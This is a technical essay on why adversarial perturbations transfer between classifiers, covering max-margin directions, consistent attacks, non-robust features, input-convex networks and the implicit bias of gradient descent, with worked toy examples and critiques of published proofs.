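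*Minimizing Maximum Model Discrepancy for Transferable Black-box Targeted Attacks* (2022) instead bounds the attack's worst-case error on an unseen classifier by its error on the surrogate plus the largest disagreement between any two classifiers in a given class. This bound is useless for the class of all linear classifiers, because that class contains the exact opposite of every classifier. Restricting the class to separators of one data set helps only partly, because they can still disagree on perturbed points. In the toy data, A and B agree on every training point but disagree once the attack on A has moved (0, 1).

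*TRS* (2021) gives upper and lower bounds on transfer between two specific models with low error. It then trains ensembles to resist transfer by making their members smoother and their gradients less alike. The gradient of a linear classifier's score is its weight vector, so the similarity of two such gradients is the cosine of the angle between the classifiers' normals. Theorem 7 hardly restricts this cosine. With BR = 10, even the version with the steeper ramp rules out only angles above about 174 degrees. Tighter results need assumptions about how the data are generated and how the classifiers are trained on them, as in the exact analysis of linear classifiers in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2025).

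## Does the shared perturbation fool the classifier or change the true class?

Theorem 7 concerns how many inputs change label under both classifiers when moved in one direction. It doesn't establish whether the new labels are wrong, because Charles and colleagues define adversarial directions without regard to the true class of the moved input. The new labels may be correct, since the shared direction runs from one class towards the other. In the toy data, moving (0, 1) down by 2 produces (0, −1), a training point whose true label is −1, so any accurate classifier should change the label along the way.

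Whether a perturbation fools a classifier therefore depends on the true classifier, the rule that gives every input its real class. Suppose that in the toy data this rule has normal (0, 1) and offset 0. If (1, 3) moves straight down, its true class changes after a distance of 3, B's label after 1.67 and A's label after 4.33. B is wrong between 1.67 and 3, and A is wrong between 3 and 4.33, but only because A keeps the old label after the true class has changed. At (0, 1), the true class and both labels change together after a distance of 1, so moving this point along the shared direction never fools either classifier.

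### Consistent attacks

Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro separate these cases in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*. They call an attack consistent if it changes the model's label but leaves the true classifier's score unchanged, and inconsistent if the true score changes. Consistency is therefore a stricter requirement than preserving the true class. For example, moving (1, 3) down by 2 fools B without changing the true class, but lowers the true score from 3 to 1, so the attack is inconsistent. Their error measures are thus lower bounds on the damage that class-preserving perturbations can do.

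If the true classifier is linear with unit normal w_0, a displacement δ leaves its score unchanged exactly when w_0·δ = 0, so a consistent attack moves the input parallel to the true boundary. If the true classifier also labels the training set correctly, it is itself a separator, and by Theorem 4, moving along the shared direction −yw* lowers its score too. The shared direction therefore isn't parallel to the true boundary, and neither is any other direction that lowers every separator's score.

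Setting the true classifier aside doesn't help. On a finite data set, for any unit vector v with w_0·v = 0, w_0 + ηv and w_0 − ηv are both normals of separators if η is positive and small enough. Their dot products with v are η and −η, so moving an input along v in either direction increases its margin on one of them. A and B are such a pair, with normals 0.6·(0, 1) ± 0.8·(1, 0). The best consistent attack moves positive inputs left on A and right on B.

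### When does a consistent attack exist?

Let τ be the cosine between a model's unit normal w and the true normal w_0. We can then write

w = τw_0 + √(1 − τ²)·e,

where e is a unit vector perpendicular to w_0. It is the direction of the model's error. A consistent perturbation can't use the part of w along w_0, so the most it can change the model's score is √(1 − τ²) per unit of length, by moving along e or −e. For classifiers without offsets, Vilucchio and colleagues conclude that a consistent attack of length at most ε exists at x exactly when

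ε√(1 − τ²) ≥ |w·x|.

The shortest consistent attack is thus 1/√(1 − τ²) times as long as the shortest unrestricted one, and none exists if τ = 1. (If the attacker faces a limit on each pixel instead, the smallest sum of absolute weights of w − μw_0, over all numbers μ, replaces √(1 − τ²).)

If the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ, the score w·x is also Gaussian, with variance wᵀΣw. The probability that a consistent attack exists is then

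2Φ(ε√(1 − τ²)/√(wᵀΣw)) − 1,

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. In the isotropic case, every feature has the same variance 1/d, so inputs have length about 1 and the probability becomes 2Φ(ε√(d(1 − τ²))) − 1. The model's error rate in this case is the angle between the two normals divided by 180 degrees. For 784 features and ε = 0.1, the formulas give:

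| Cosine τ with the true normal | Error rate | Length of consistent attack relative to unrestricted | Inputs open to a consistent attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 1.15 | 98% |
| 0.9 | 14% | 2.3 | 78% |
| 0.99 | 4.5% | 7.1 | 31% |

For any fixed ε and any τ below 1, the probability approaches 1 as d grows, because a typical score shrinks like 1/√d while the change an attacker can cause does not. More data brings τ closer to 1, but Vilucchio and colleagues point out that even the best possible estimator doesn't reach τ = 1 with a finite amount of data per feature, unless the true weights are special, such as discrete or sparse.

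### Do extra parameters help?

Vilucchio and colleagues also study a model in which the true class depends on d hidden variables. The classifier sees p noisy features computed from these variables, and the attacker perturbs the variables themselves. The model is overparameterised when p exceeds d. They measure vulnerability in two ways. The consistent boundary error is the share of inputs that the classifier labels correctly until a consistent attack changes its prediction. The consistent robust error also includes the inputs that the classifier gets wrong without any attack.

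Over the plotted range, adding features lowers the robust error, while the boundary error stays flat or rises slightly. The robust error is the ordinary error rate plus the boundary error, so the ordinary error rate must be falling faster than the boundary error rises. Both trends reverse when the number of features becomes extremely large relative to the number of training points. The boundary error then falls, but the ordinary error rises by more, so the robust error rises.

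A two-layer neural network trained on the same kind of data showed the same trends as the moderate range. In tests on handwritten digits and shoe images, the boundary error also rose with overparameterisation, but the robust error could rise or fall depending on the amount of data. Extra parameters therefore have no single effect on consistent attacks, even in a model simple enough to solve exactly.

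### Do consistent attacks transfer?

Vilucchio and colleagues analyse one model at a time. Applying their isotropic setting to two models takes a short calculation that is not in their paper.

Train two classifiers on independent samples, and suppose that each normal has cosine τ with the true one:

w_1 = τw_0 + √(1 − τ²)·e_1 and w_2 = τw_0 + √(1 − τ²)·e_2.

With equal variances, and a training method that treats all directions alike, nothing in the problem favours one direction perpendicular to w_0 over another. The errors e_1 and e_2 are therefore independent random directions, and their dot product is typically about 1/√d in size, with either sign. Hence

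w_1·w_2 = τ² + (1 − τ²)(e_1·e_2) ≈ τ².

The cosine between the two classifiers is about 0.81 for τ = 0.9 and 0.25 for τ = 0.5.

An ordinary attack on the first classifier therefore transfers to the second, but it also changes the true class. Moving along −w_1 lowers the first classifier's score by 1 per unit of distance, the true score by τ and the second classifier's score by only τ². If a positive input lies at the same distance t from all three boundaries, the first classifier's label changes after t, the true class after t/τ and the second classifier's label after t/τ². The second classifier's new label is then correct, and its old label was wrong between t/τ and t/τ². The attack changes the second classifier's label from right to wrong only at inputs that lie considerably closer to its boundary than to the true one.

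A consistent attack on the first classifier moves the input along e_1 or −e_1. It changes the second classifier's score by only √(1 − τ²)(e_1·e_2) per unit of length, and in the wrong direction for half of all pairs of classifiers. With 784 features, τ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the attack shifts the first classifier's score by more than its typical size but the second's by about 4% of its typical size, so consistent attacks hardly transfer in this setting.

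An attacker who knows both classifiers can still fool both consistently by moving against e_1 + e_2, which takes a perturbation about 1.4 times as long as fooling one of them does. Attacking the average of many surrogates doesn't achieve this for an unseen target, because the surrogates' errors cancel and the average's normal approaches w_0. The ensemble's perturbation transfers better than a single surrogate's, but only because it points more directly toward the other true class. For τ = 0.5, the average of 100 normals has a cosine of 0.985 with w_0 and 0.49 with a new classifier's normal, compared with 0.25 for a single surrogate.

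Gradients of deep networks don't fit this calculation. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) reports that the gradients of different large image classifiers are almost orthogonal on most images, although untargeted attacks transfer between them. In the linear model, a cosine near zero would mean that τ is also near zero and that the classifiers are barely more accurate than guessing. A network's gradient describes its score only near one input, so comparing gradients may miss what two networks have in common.

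Consistent attacks transfer between linear classifiers only if the errors e_1 and e_2 point in similar directions, which requires a common cause. The classifiers may have learned from the same training points, or the features may have very unequal variances. The training method may also favour certain solutions, such as those with large margins.

### Tilted boundaries

Tanay and Griffin trace adversarial examples to directions in which the data hardly vary. Their baseline is the nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns each input to the class with the closer mean. Its normal is the difference between the class means. They measure the strength of a linear classifier's adversarial examples by the angle between its normal and the nearest-centroid normal, provided the classifier's boundary passes near the midpoint between the means.

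Suppose we tilt a boundary by adding weight along a direction z in which the data have variance v_z. Let v be the variance along the rest of the normal, and let θ be the normal's inclination towards z. For Gaussian data, tilting from θ_1 to θ_2 changes the labels of a share

(1/π)·[arctan(√(v_z/v)·tan θ_2) − arctan(√(v_z/v)·tan θ_1)]

of the inputs. With v = 1 and v_z = 0.000001, tilting from 9 to 81 degrees changes only 0.2% of the labels. Yet it brings the boundary about six times closer to a typical input. A test set would barely register the tilt, but an attacker could exploit it with a small step along z.

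Real classifiers tilt this way if they fit the training data too closely. Tanay and Griffin trained soft-margin SVMs on handwritten 3s and 7s with C between 0.00001 and 10. The normal was about 4 degrees from the difference of means at the smallest C and 83 degrees at the largest. The test error was lowest at C = 0.01. As C increased further, the training error approached zero, the test error rose, and more of the weight moved to low-variance directions. Tanay and Griffin therefore distinguish a tilt that improves accuracy from a further tilt that only overfits, and they suspect that such overfitting also causes the adversarial examples of deep networks.

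The max-margin direction can be tilted. Tanay and Griffin generated images whose left half was noise and whose right half was black in one class and white in the other, then replaced 5% of the images with pure noise. A soft-margin SVM ended up about 3 degrees from the difference of means. A hard-margin SVM ended up about 87 degrees from it, and its adversarial perturbations were barely visible. By Theorem 4, the hard-margin direction works against every classifier that separates these images. The true rule, which depends only on the right half, isn't one of them, because it mislabels some of the noise images. The earlier argument that a shared direction must also change the true class therefore doesn't apply here. All the separators have memorised the same noise, so they share a weakness that the true rule doesn't have.

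Classifiers trained on different samples fit different noise. Both may tilt into the same small subspace, because the low-variance directions are a property of the data, but overfitting doesn't make them tilt the same way within it. If their errors were random directions in the same 29 dimensions, for example, the cosine between them would typically be about 0.19 in size, compared with 0.04 in all 784, and it would still be negative half the time. Overfitting to independent samples can therefore make the errors more alike in orientation, but it doesn't explain why they would agree in sign.

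Preprocessing can be a more systematic cause. When Tanay and Griffin rescaled the digits so that all principal components had equal variance, the SVM gave very large weight to components that had hardly varied before. It misclassified only 1.5% of the test digits, but changes of length around 10⁻¹⁸ could fool it. Two classifiers that use this rescaling would at least depend on the same fragile components.

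### Fragile features that predict the class

A low-variance direction can also carry real information about the class. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, attribute adversarial examples to such information. They define a feature as any function f of the input, scaled to mean 0 and variance 1. A feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average, and robustly useful if the average stays positive under the worst allowed perturbation of each input. A useful feature that fails this second test is non-robust. Training only for accuracy does not penalize the use of non-robust features, and classifiers trained on different samples will tend to learn the same ones because they belong to the data distribution.

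In their Gaussian model, inputs with label y have mean yμ and covariance Σ, and the most accurate classifier has a normal along Σ⁻¹μ. If the features are uncorrelated, each feature's weight is its mean divided by its variance. Suppose the first feature has mean 1 and variance 1, and the second has mean 0.1 and variance 0.0025. The best weights are then 1 and 40. The classifier with these weights has an error rate of 1.3%, compared with about 16% for the nearest-centroid classifier, but its boundary is 0.125 from each class mean, compared with about 1 for nearest-centroid. The normal of the most accurate classifier is 83 degrees from the difference of means.

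This boundary is tilted, and in this case the tilt improves accuracy. Every accurate classifier must give the second feature a large positive weight, whatever sample it is trained on, so an attack on that feature transfers between these classifiers and shifts each one's score in the intended direction.

Whether such an attack is consistent depends on what defines the true class. Suppose people perceive only the first feature. Moving an input from the positive mean to the boundary along the classifier's normal changes that feature by 0.003, so people see the same class as before. If the most accurate classifier for the data defines the true class instead, the attack is inconsistent because it reduces the true score from 5 to 0. Ilyas and colleagues therefore regard adversarial vulnerability as a mismatch between human notions of similarity and the geometry of the data.

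The two accounts agree on much of the geometry. In the model of Ilyas and colleagues, adversarial training keeps the estimated means the same but increases the small variances, which reduces the weight on fragile features. Kim, Seo and Jeon conjecture a similar effect in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019), where adversarial training removes tilting along low-variance directions. The accounts differ on whether the tilt reflects chance patterns in the training sample or patterns that also hold for new inputs.

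Ilyas and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10. They slightly perturbed each training image so that a standard network assigned it a randomly chosen class, then relabeled the image with that class. Most of the new labels looked wrong to people. Yet a new network trained only on these images correctly classified 63.3% of the original test images, compared with 10% for guessing. In a harder version, each image's new label was always the class after its original one, so the visible content consistently pointed to the wrong label. The new network still reached 43.7%. The perturbations therefore did more than exploit quirks of the first network, because a second network learned to classify ordinary images from them.

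Their evidence on transfer is weaker. They trained five network architectures on the relabelled images from the harder version and found that the architectures with higher test accuracy were also more susceptible to attacks transferred from the original network. This fits the idea of common features, but five architectures is a small sample, and general similarity to the original network could produce the same pattern.

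### Replies since 2019

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial examples that don't transfer between models and contain no features another network can learn from. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such examples exist and claim only that non-robust features are one cause of adversarial examples. From the τ² calculation, we should expect some attacks to transfer because they exploit features that all classifiers learn, and others not to because they exploit errors peculiar to one classifier.

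Ilyas and colleagues concede, citing Goh's *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019), that a feature could meet their definition of useful and non-robust by being the sum of a robust useful feature and a fragile useless one. A boundary tilted by overfitting has this form, so the definition alone can't distinguish their account from Tanay and Griffin's. The relabelling experiment can, because a fragile useless feature would not help a new network classify ordinary test images.

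In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) found that non-robust features help in supervised learning but are of little use in contrastive learning, masked image modelling and diffusion models, which learn without labels. They call these features shortcuts of a particular learning paradigm. If they are right, perturbations transfer partly because of a shared training method and not only because of shared data. That would still explain transfer between two supervised classifiers, but it gives less reason to expect transfer to a model trained in another way.

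More recent work examines whether adversarial examples arise from superposition, in which a network represents more features than a layer has dimensions. The features then overlap, so a change to one affects others. Gorton and Lewis, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), found about twice as much interference between features in non-robust models as in robust ones. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) shows in synthetic settings that superposition is enough to create adversarial examples, and attributes transfer to the similar interference patterns that models develop on similar data.

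Superposition and non-robust features can both be part of the explanation. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026), adversarial training on synthetic data made a network drop exactly the features that were designed to be non-robust. The network then had fewer features to represent, so it needed less superposition. The experimenters could confirm the exact match only because they knew which features were non-robust, which nobody knows for photographs. Superposition can't explain transfer between linear classifiers that work directly on pixels, because they have no intermediate layer in which features could overlap.

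## Does the argument carry over to neural networks with convex decision regions?

The proofs for linear classifiers rely on the score changing at the same rate along parallel lines. A neural network's score need not do this, so a direction that flips one input may have no effect on another with the same label. Charles and colleagues show that one direction can still flip every input with a given label if the region with that label is convex, meaning it contains the straight segment between any two of its points. Both regions of a linear classifier are convex, but only one has to be in the networks they study.

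### Why some networks have a convex region

A two-layer ReLU network passes the input through L hidden units and adds up the results:

f(x) = a_1σ(w_1·x + b_1) + … + a_Lσ(w_L·x + b_L), where σ(z) = max(0, z).

The function σ is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), so each hidden unit computes a linear score and replaces negative values with zero. The w_i need not have length 1 here. The network outputs +1 if f(x) exceeds a threshold T, and −1 otherwise.

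In the simplest case, every output weight a_i is 1 and T is 0. No term of the sum can be negative, so f(x) is zero only if every hidden unit outputs zero. The region labelled −1 therefore consists of the points where w_i·x + b_i ≤ 0 for every i. Each condition defines a half-space, the set of points on one side of a hyperplane. The line segment between any two points in the region stays inside every half-space, so the region is convex (Charles and colleagues, Lemma 13).

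Lemma 14 covers any non-negative output weights and any positive threshold. If a_i ≥ 0, then a_iσ(z) is the larger of 0 and a_iz, so f(x) is the largest sum of a_i(w_i·x + b_i) over any subset of the hidden units. Therefore f(x) ≤ T exactly when every subset's sum is at most T. Each non-empty subset gives one half-space, and the region labelled −1 is the intersection of these half-spaces. Ten hidden units give up to 1,023 of them.

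The argument needs non-negative output weights. A negative weight turns the larger of two values into the smaller, and the region can then fall apart. With a single input feature x, the network

f(x) = σ(x + 1) − 2σ(x) + σ(x − 1)

is a tent that rises from 0 at x = −1 to 1 at x = 0 and returns to 0 at x = 1. If T = 1/2, the label is −1 on both sides of the tent. Moving right from −1 reaches the region labelled +1, but moving right from 2 never does.

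A deep network can have a convex decision region. *Input Convex Neural Networks* (2016) proves that a network's output is a convex function of its input if all weights after the first layer are non-negative and every activation function is convex and non-decreasing, as ReLU is. Between any two points on its graph, a convex function never rises above the straight line joining them, so the inputs where it stays below a threshold form a convex region. The proof goes layer by layer, using the facts that a sum of convex functions with non-negative weights is convex and that applying a convex, non-decreasing function to a convex function gives another convex function. The offsets can still be negative, and so can the weights on direct connections from the input to later layers. *Input convex neural networks as surrogates in mathematical optimisation* (2026) describes these connections as a way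 to let the networks represent more functions. *The Curious Case of Convex Neural Networks* (2020) notes that turning a convex network's score into a probability changes no label, which is also true of linear classifiers.

### One direction for the whole region

Charles and colleagues state in Theorem 11 that a single direction works against every classifier that labels the data correctly and has a convex decision region for one label, here −1. The direction runs from any training point p with label −1 to any training point r with label +1.

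To prove it, let C be the region that one such classifier labels −1, and suppose that C is closed, meaning that it includes its boundary. Every closed convex set is an intersection of half-spaces, possibly infinitely many. Since r lies outside C, it lies outside at least one of them. Write that half-space as u·x + e ≤ 0. Then

u·p + e ≤ 0 < u·r + e,

so u·(r − p) > 0. Now take any other input x in C. Moving it by c(r − p) raises u·x + e by c times this positive number, so x must eventually leave the half-space, and C with it. In other words, if a straight ray leaves a closed convex region from one starting point, parallel rays leave it from every starting point. They also never come back, because u·x + e keeps rising.

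The argument needs only one such half-space, which acts as a linear classifier with p on one side and r on the other. The printed proof instead includes the false claim that u·(r − p) is positive for every half-space that bounds C. If C is a strip between two parallel lines, any move towards one line is a move away from the other, so u·(r − p) cannot be positive for both half-spaces.

Charles and colleagues also require the classifier to be continuous, but a function that outputs only two labels is continuous only if it gives every input the same label. The theorem needs a region that is either closed or open, and a network with a continuous score always has one. Convexity alone would not be enough. For example, if the region were the half-plane x₁ > 0 together with the origin, a point moving straight up would leave the region if it started at the origin but not if it started at (1, 0).

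Theorems 10 and 15 apply this result to the networks of Lemmas 13 and 14. Theorem 16 covers a third kind of network, which outputs +1 only if every hidden unit is positive. The region this network labels +1 is convex, so the shared direction runs from a +1 training point to a −1 training point. It works at inputs labelled +1.

The proof uses only two training points, p and r. If a network with a convex region labels both correctly, the direction from p to r works at every input in the region, even if the network mislabels all the other training points. Theorem 12 also relaxes the convexity condition, allowing the region labelled −1 to have any shape if some convex set contains it and excludes r. The printed statement omits the requirement that the set exclude r. Without this requirement, the convex set could be the whole input space, and the theorem would cover every classifier.

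### Why the max-margin direction can fail

A linear classifier is a network with one hidden unit, since σ(w·x + b) is positive exactly when w·x + b is. The direction from p to r therefore works against linear separators as well as networks (Charles and colleagues, Corollary 17). The max-margin direction w* works against every linear separator by Theorem 4, but it is not guaranteed to work against the networks.

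The network printed in their appendix A.9 to prove this doesn't do so, because it equals |x₁ + x₂/4 + 1/2|, which is positive at all three of its training points, so they all get the same label. A small change gives an example that works. Keep their data, with (−1, 1) and (1, 1) labelled +1 and (0, −1) labelled −1, and use the network

f(x) = σ(x₁ − 1/2) + σ(−x₁ − 1/2),

where a positive output means +1. It gives 1/2 at both positive points and 0 at the negative one, so all three labels are correct. The region labelled −1 is the vertical strip with x₁ between −1/2 and 1/2.

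The positive hull is the segment between (−1, 1) and (1, 1), and its nearest point to (0, −1) is (0, 1), so w* = (0, 1). A point moved straight up from (0, −1) never leaves the strip, so w* is not an adversarial direction for this network at (0, −1). A point moved from there along (1, 2), towards the training point (1, 1), leaves the strip at (1/2, 0), after a distance of about 1.12.

The max-margin direction fails because it points at (0, 1), which is the average of two training points rather than a training point itself. Every linear separator must label that average +1, since its +1 region is convex. The network's +1 region, everything outside the strip, isn't convex, so the network can label two points +1 and their midpoint −1. The difference between the class means also points straight up here and fails for the same reason.

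For a finite data set, a direction works against every classifier that fits the data and has a closed convex −1 region exactly when it points from some point in the hull of the −1 training points to a +1 training point. The proof above shows that all of these directions work, since C contains the whole negative hull. For any other direction v, sweeping the negative hull along v without end gives a closed convex set that contains no +1 training point, and no input in this set can leave it by moving along v. The set also has finitely many flat sides, so some network of the simplest kind, with enough hidden units, has exactly this set as its −1 region.

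In the example, the negative hull is one point, so only (1, 2) and (−1, 2) work against every such network. Against linear separators, every direction between those two also works, including w*. In the earlier four-point toy data, w* runs from (0, −1) to (0, 1), which are both training points, so it works against the networks too.

Charles and colleagues suggest, based on this asymmetry, that adversarial directions transfer more easily from complicated classifiers to simple ones than the other way round, and they test this on handwritten digits. The theorem supports the idea only for directions built from training points. The shortest adversarial perturbation for the strip network at (0, −1) is a horizontal move of length 1/2, which doesn't change the max-margin separator's score. This perturbation therefore doesn't transfer to the linear classifier, and w* doesn't transfer to the network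 either.

### The other class

Theorem 11 covers only inputs in the convex region. Adding two hidden units to the strip network,

σ(x₂ + 1/2) + σ(−x₂ − 3/2),

closes the strip into a square of side 1 around (0, −1). The network still labels all three points correctly. To reach the square, (−1, 1) has to move right and (1, 1) has to move left, so no direction works at both positive points. Reversing the sign of the shared direction, which is all that linear classifiers require, doesn't help here.

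Convexity even protects the other class. Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks*, use the fact that a convex function never falls below its tangent planes. If f(x) is above the threshold T, then for any displacement δ

f(x + δ) ≥ f(x) + ∇f(x)·δ,

where ∇f(x) is the gradient of f at x. No perturbation shorter than (f(x) − T)/‖∇f(x)‖ can therefore change the label from +1 to −1. For the strip network at (1, 1), this gives 1/2, which is exactly the distance to the strip.

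Their method suits problems in which attackers want only one kind of misclassification. A spammer, for example, wants the filter to accept spam and gains nothing when it rejects an honest email. Pfrommer and colleagues therefore assign the convex region to the class that nobody has a reason to attack. Theorem 11 still holds for honest emails, but a spammer has little use for the perturbation direction it provides.

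### How far must the input move?

The theorem gives no limit on the length of the perturbation. The training point p itself needs at most the full distance to r. For another input x, the distance depends on the half-space that separates r from the region. Suppose that p lies at distance t_p inside its boundary, r at distance t_r outside and x at distance t inside. Then x has left the region once

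c > t/(t_p + t_r),

though it may cross another side of the region sooner. If p and r both lie close to the boundary and x lies deep inside, c can be enormous, as it was for the linear separator F at (10, 1).

A single perturbation does move all n₋ training points labelled −1 out of the region. It is n₋(r − m), where m is the mean of those points. The earlier argument for linear separators proves this when applied to the half-space that excludes r. As in the linear case, the perturbation is impractically long on a large data set.

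### Which data can these networks fit?

A classifier with a convex −1 region can fit a finite data set perfectly if and only if no +1 training point lies in the convex hull of the −1 points. Pfrommer and colleagues call such data convexly separable and prove that an input-convex ReLU network can fit them perfectly. The condition is weaker than linear separability because the convex hulls of the two classes may overlap. Whether it holds can depend on which class is assigned the convex region.

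They tested convex separability on the cats and dogs of CIFAR-10 by trying to rebuild each cat as a weighted average of dogs, and each dog as a weighted average of cats. Every attempt left a clear error, so a convex region can contain either class and exclude the other. They also prove that random points are convexly separable with certainty when there are at least as many dimensions as points. But random points in that many dimensions are almost surely linearly separable too, so the proof is little help in judging what networks add. With more points than dimensions, their lower bound on the probability of convex separability weakens quickly. It is practically zero for 1,000 points per class in 784 dimensions, so the direct test on images is better evidence.

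Training has not found the perfect fit. Without further changes, their network reached only 73.4% accuracy on the cat and dog training images, and they leave closing this gap as an open problem. Theorem 11 still applies to such a network. If it is equally accurate on both classes, it labels both a randomly chosen cat and a randomly chosen dog correctly about 54% of the time. When it does, the direction between them works throughout the convex region. On easier tasks, such as telling handwritten 3s from 8s, the same kind of network was highly accurate.

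The network for cats and dogs performed better when it was also given the absolute difference between each pixel value and the average for its color channel. The score is then convex in these new features but not necessarily in the pixels, so Theorem 11 no longer guarantees a shared direction in the image itself.

A similar problem arises with more than two labels. Theorem 8 compares two labels by subtracting their scores, but the difference of two convex functions may not be convex. So a network can have no convex decision region even if all its scores are convex.

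### Ordinary networks

Ordinary training doesn't restrict the signs of the weights, and the resulting regions don't appear to be convex. The boundary of a convex region can bend only one way, like the surface of a ball. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* measured the curvature of ResNet decision boundaries at points near 50 correctly classified CIFAR-10 images. At every point, the boundary bent one way along some directions and the opposite way along others, so neither of the two regions that met there was convex. The study doesn't cover non-smooth activations such as ReLU.

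Researchers have found evidence for properties weaker than convexity. *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017) reports that the regions of deep networks seem to be connected, meaning that any two points in a region can be joined by a continuous path inside it. *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers* (2026) argues that they are also simply connected, meaning that any loop inside a region can shrink to a point without leaving the region. Neither property is enough for the ray argument. For example, an L-shaped region with endless arms, one pointing up and one pointing right, is simply connected. Moving up from the corner never leaves the region, but moving up from a point far along the right arm does.

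Adversarial training brings networks closer to the linear case. In the same curvature measurements, it made the boundary flatter, both near adversarial examples and between ordinary test images. When the boundary is flatter, a direction that works at one input can be expected to work at inputs farther away, but it is not guaranteed to work for a whole class.

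## Does training push classifiers towards the same vulnerable direction?

Theorem 4 covers every linear separator, however it was found. In practice, most classifiers are trained with gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that lowers the training loss fastest. On separable data, gradient descent drives linear classifiers towards the max-margin separator. The max-margin direction, which works against any linear separator if the perturbation is large enough, is then also close to the best attack on each of these classifiers.

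### Gradient descent finds the max-margin separator

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, prove this for linear classifiers without an offset. They study losses such as the logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−u)), where u = y(w·x) is the score of a training point multiplied by its label. On separable data, no finite w minimises the total loss, because lengthening a separator's weight vector always lowers it. The weights therefore grow without limit, but their direction settles. After t steps,

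w(t) = ŵ ln t + ρ(t),

where ŵ is the SVM's weight vector in Cortes and Vapnik's form. For almost every data set the remainder ρ(t) stays bounded, so the first term eventually dominates it. The starting weights affect only the remainder.

This happens because the loss is close to e^(−u) when u is large, so a training point contributes about e^(−u)·yx to the next change in w. The factor e^(−u) is about 22,000 times smaller for a point with u = 20 than for one with u = 10, and doubling w squares that ratio. Eventually only the points nearest to the boundary matter, and w becomes a non-negative weighted sum of their y_i x_i, which is the condition that characterises the SVM.

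The toy classifiers A and B show how quickly two training runs approach the same direction. Each run starts with the classifier's normal as its weights and uses the loss e^(−u), with steps so small that the weights follow a smooth path (gradient flow). The first coordinate of w soon levels off, at about 0.86 for A and −0.63 for B, while the second keeps growing, roughly as ln(2t) after training time t.

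| Training time t | Total loss | Angle between the two normals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | above 1 | 106° |
| 100 | about 0.01 | 16° |
| 10,000 | about 0.0001 | 8.6° |
| 100,000,000 | about 0.00000001 | 4.4° |

Squaring the training time only halves the angle, which matches the general rate that Soudry and colleagues prove. The loss falls like 1/t, but the error in direction falls only like 1/ln t. Dividing each step by the length of the gradient speeds up convergence to about ln t/√t, according to *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018). The slow rate hardly matters for transfer, because the cosine is already 0.96 at 16 degrees, so an attack on one classifier needs to be only about 4% longer to lower the other's score by the same amount.

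The separator that training converges to depends on the algorithm. Coordinate descent, which changes one weight at a time, can converge to the separator with the largest margin in the max norm. Soudry and colleagues note that Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, also changes the outcome. Adding an offset can change it too. If the offset enters as the weight of an extra feature that always equals 1, gradient descent minimises ‖w‖² + b² instead of ‖w‖², which can tilt the boundary. A perturbation along the max-margin direction still works against all these separators, but a smaller perturbation in another direction may also work.

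### A hundred orthogonal inputs

How short is the shared perturbation once training has finished? Take n mutually orthogonal inputs of length √d, half with label +1 and half with label −1. The sum of all the y_i x_i has length √(nd), so its unit vector is

w = (y_1x_1 + … + y_nx_n)/√(nd).

Every input then lies at the same distance from the boundary, because y_i(w·x_i) = d/√(nd) = √(d/n). No unit vector has a larger margin. For any unit vector, the n signed distances sum to its dot product with Σ y_i x_i, which is at most √(nd), so the smallest distance is at most √(d/n). Adding an offset doesn't change this limit when the labels are balanced, because the offset cancels from the sum.

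With d = 10,000 and n = 100, each input has length 100 and lies about 141 from every other input. Yet a step of just over 10 along the max-margin direction flips the classification of any of them. That step subtracts 1% of every input in the same class, including the input itself, and adds 1% of every input in the opposite class. Each of these 100 changes lowers the score by 1% of its original value, so together they reduce it to zero. Because the changes are perpendicular to each other and each has length 1, their sum has length only 10.

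No linear separator of these data can be more robust, but a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training input would withstand any perturbation shorter than about 71. A neural network can also have a boundary far from all the inputs, so if it is as fragile as the linear classifier, training must be part of the reason.

### Why small weights can mean a fragile network

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, study two-layer ReLU networks like those in the previous section, except that the output weights can have either sign, so neither decision region need be convex. Write N(x) for the network's output, and let hidden unit j have incoming weights w_j, offset b_j and output weight v_j. Let θ be the list of all the weights and offsets in both layers. Lyu and Li, and Ji and Telgarsky, had already shown where training takes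 θ. If gradient flow with the logistic or exponential loss reaches a low enough loss to classify every training input correctly, the direction of θ converges to a point that meets the first-order optimality conditions of

minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to y_i N(x_i) ≥ 1 for every i.

These are the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions. A point that meets them may not be the minimum, or even a local minimum.

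The problem looks like the SVM's, but its margin means something else. For a linear classifier, a short weight vector means a large distance between the inputs and the boundary. In a network, ‖θ‖ also counts the offsets and the second layer, and making it small can bring the boundary closer. The three networks below all output exactly y_i at each of the 100 orthogonal inputs. (Multiplying a hidden unit's incoming weights and offset by a positive number and dividing its output weight by the same number leaves N unchanged, so the table gives the smallest ‖θ‖² that this allows.)

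| Hidden units | ‖θ‖² | Shortest perturbation that changes a label |
|---|---|---|
| One per input, with w_j = 2x_j/d and b_j = −1 | 200 | at least 50 |
| One per input, with w_j = x_j/d and no offset | 2 | about 14 |
| One per class, with w equal to the sum of the class's inputs divided by d, and no offset | 0.28 | 10 |

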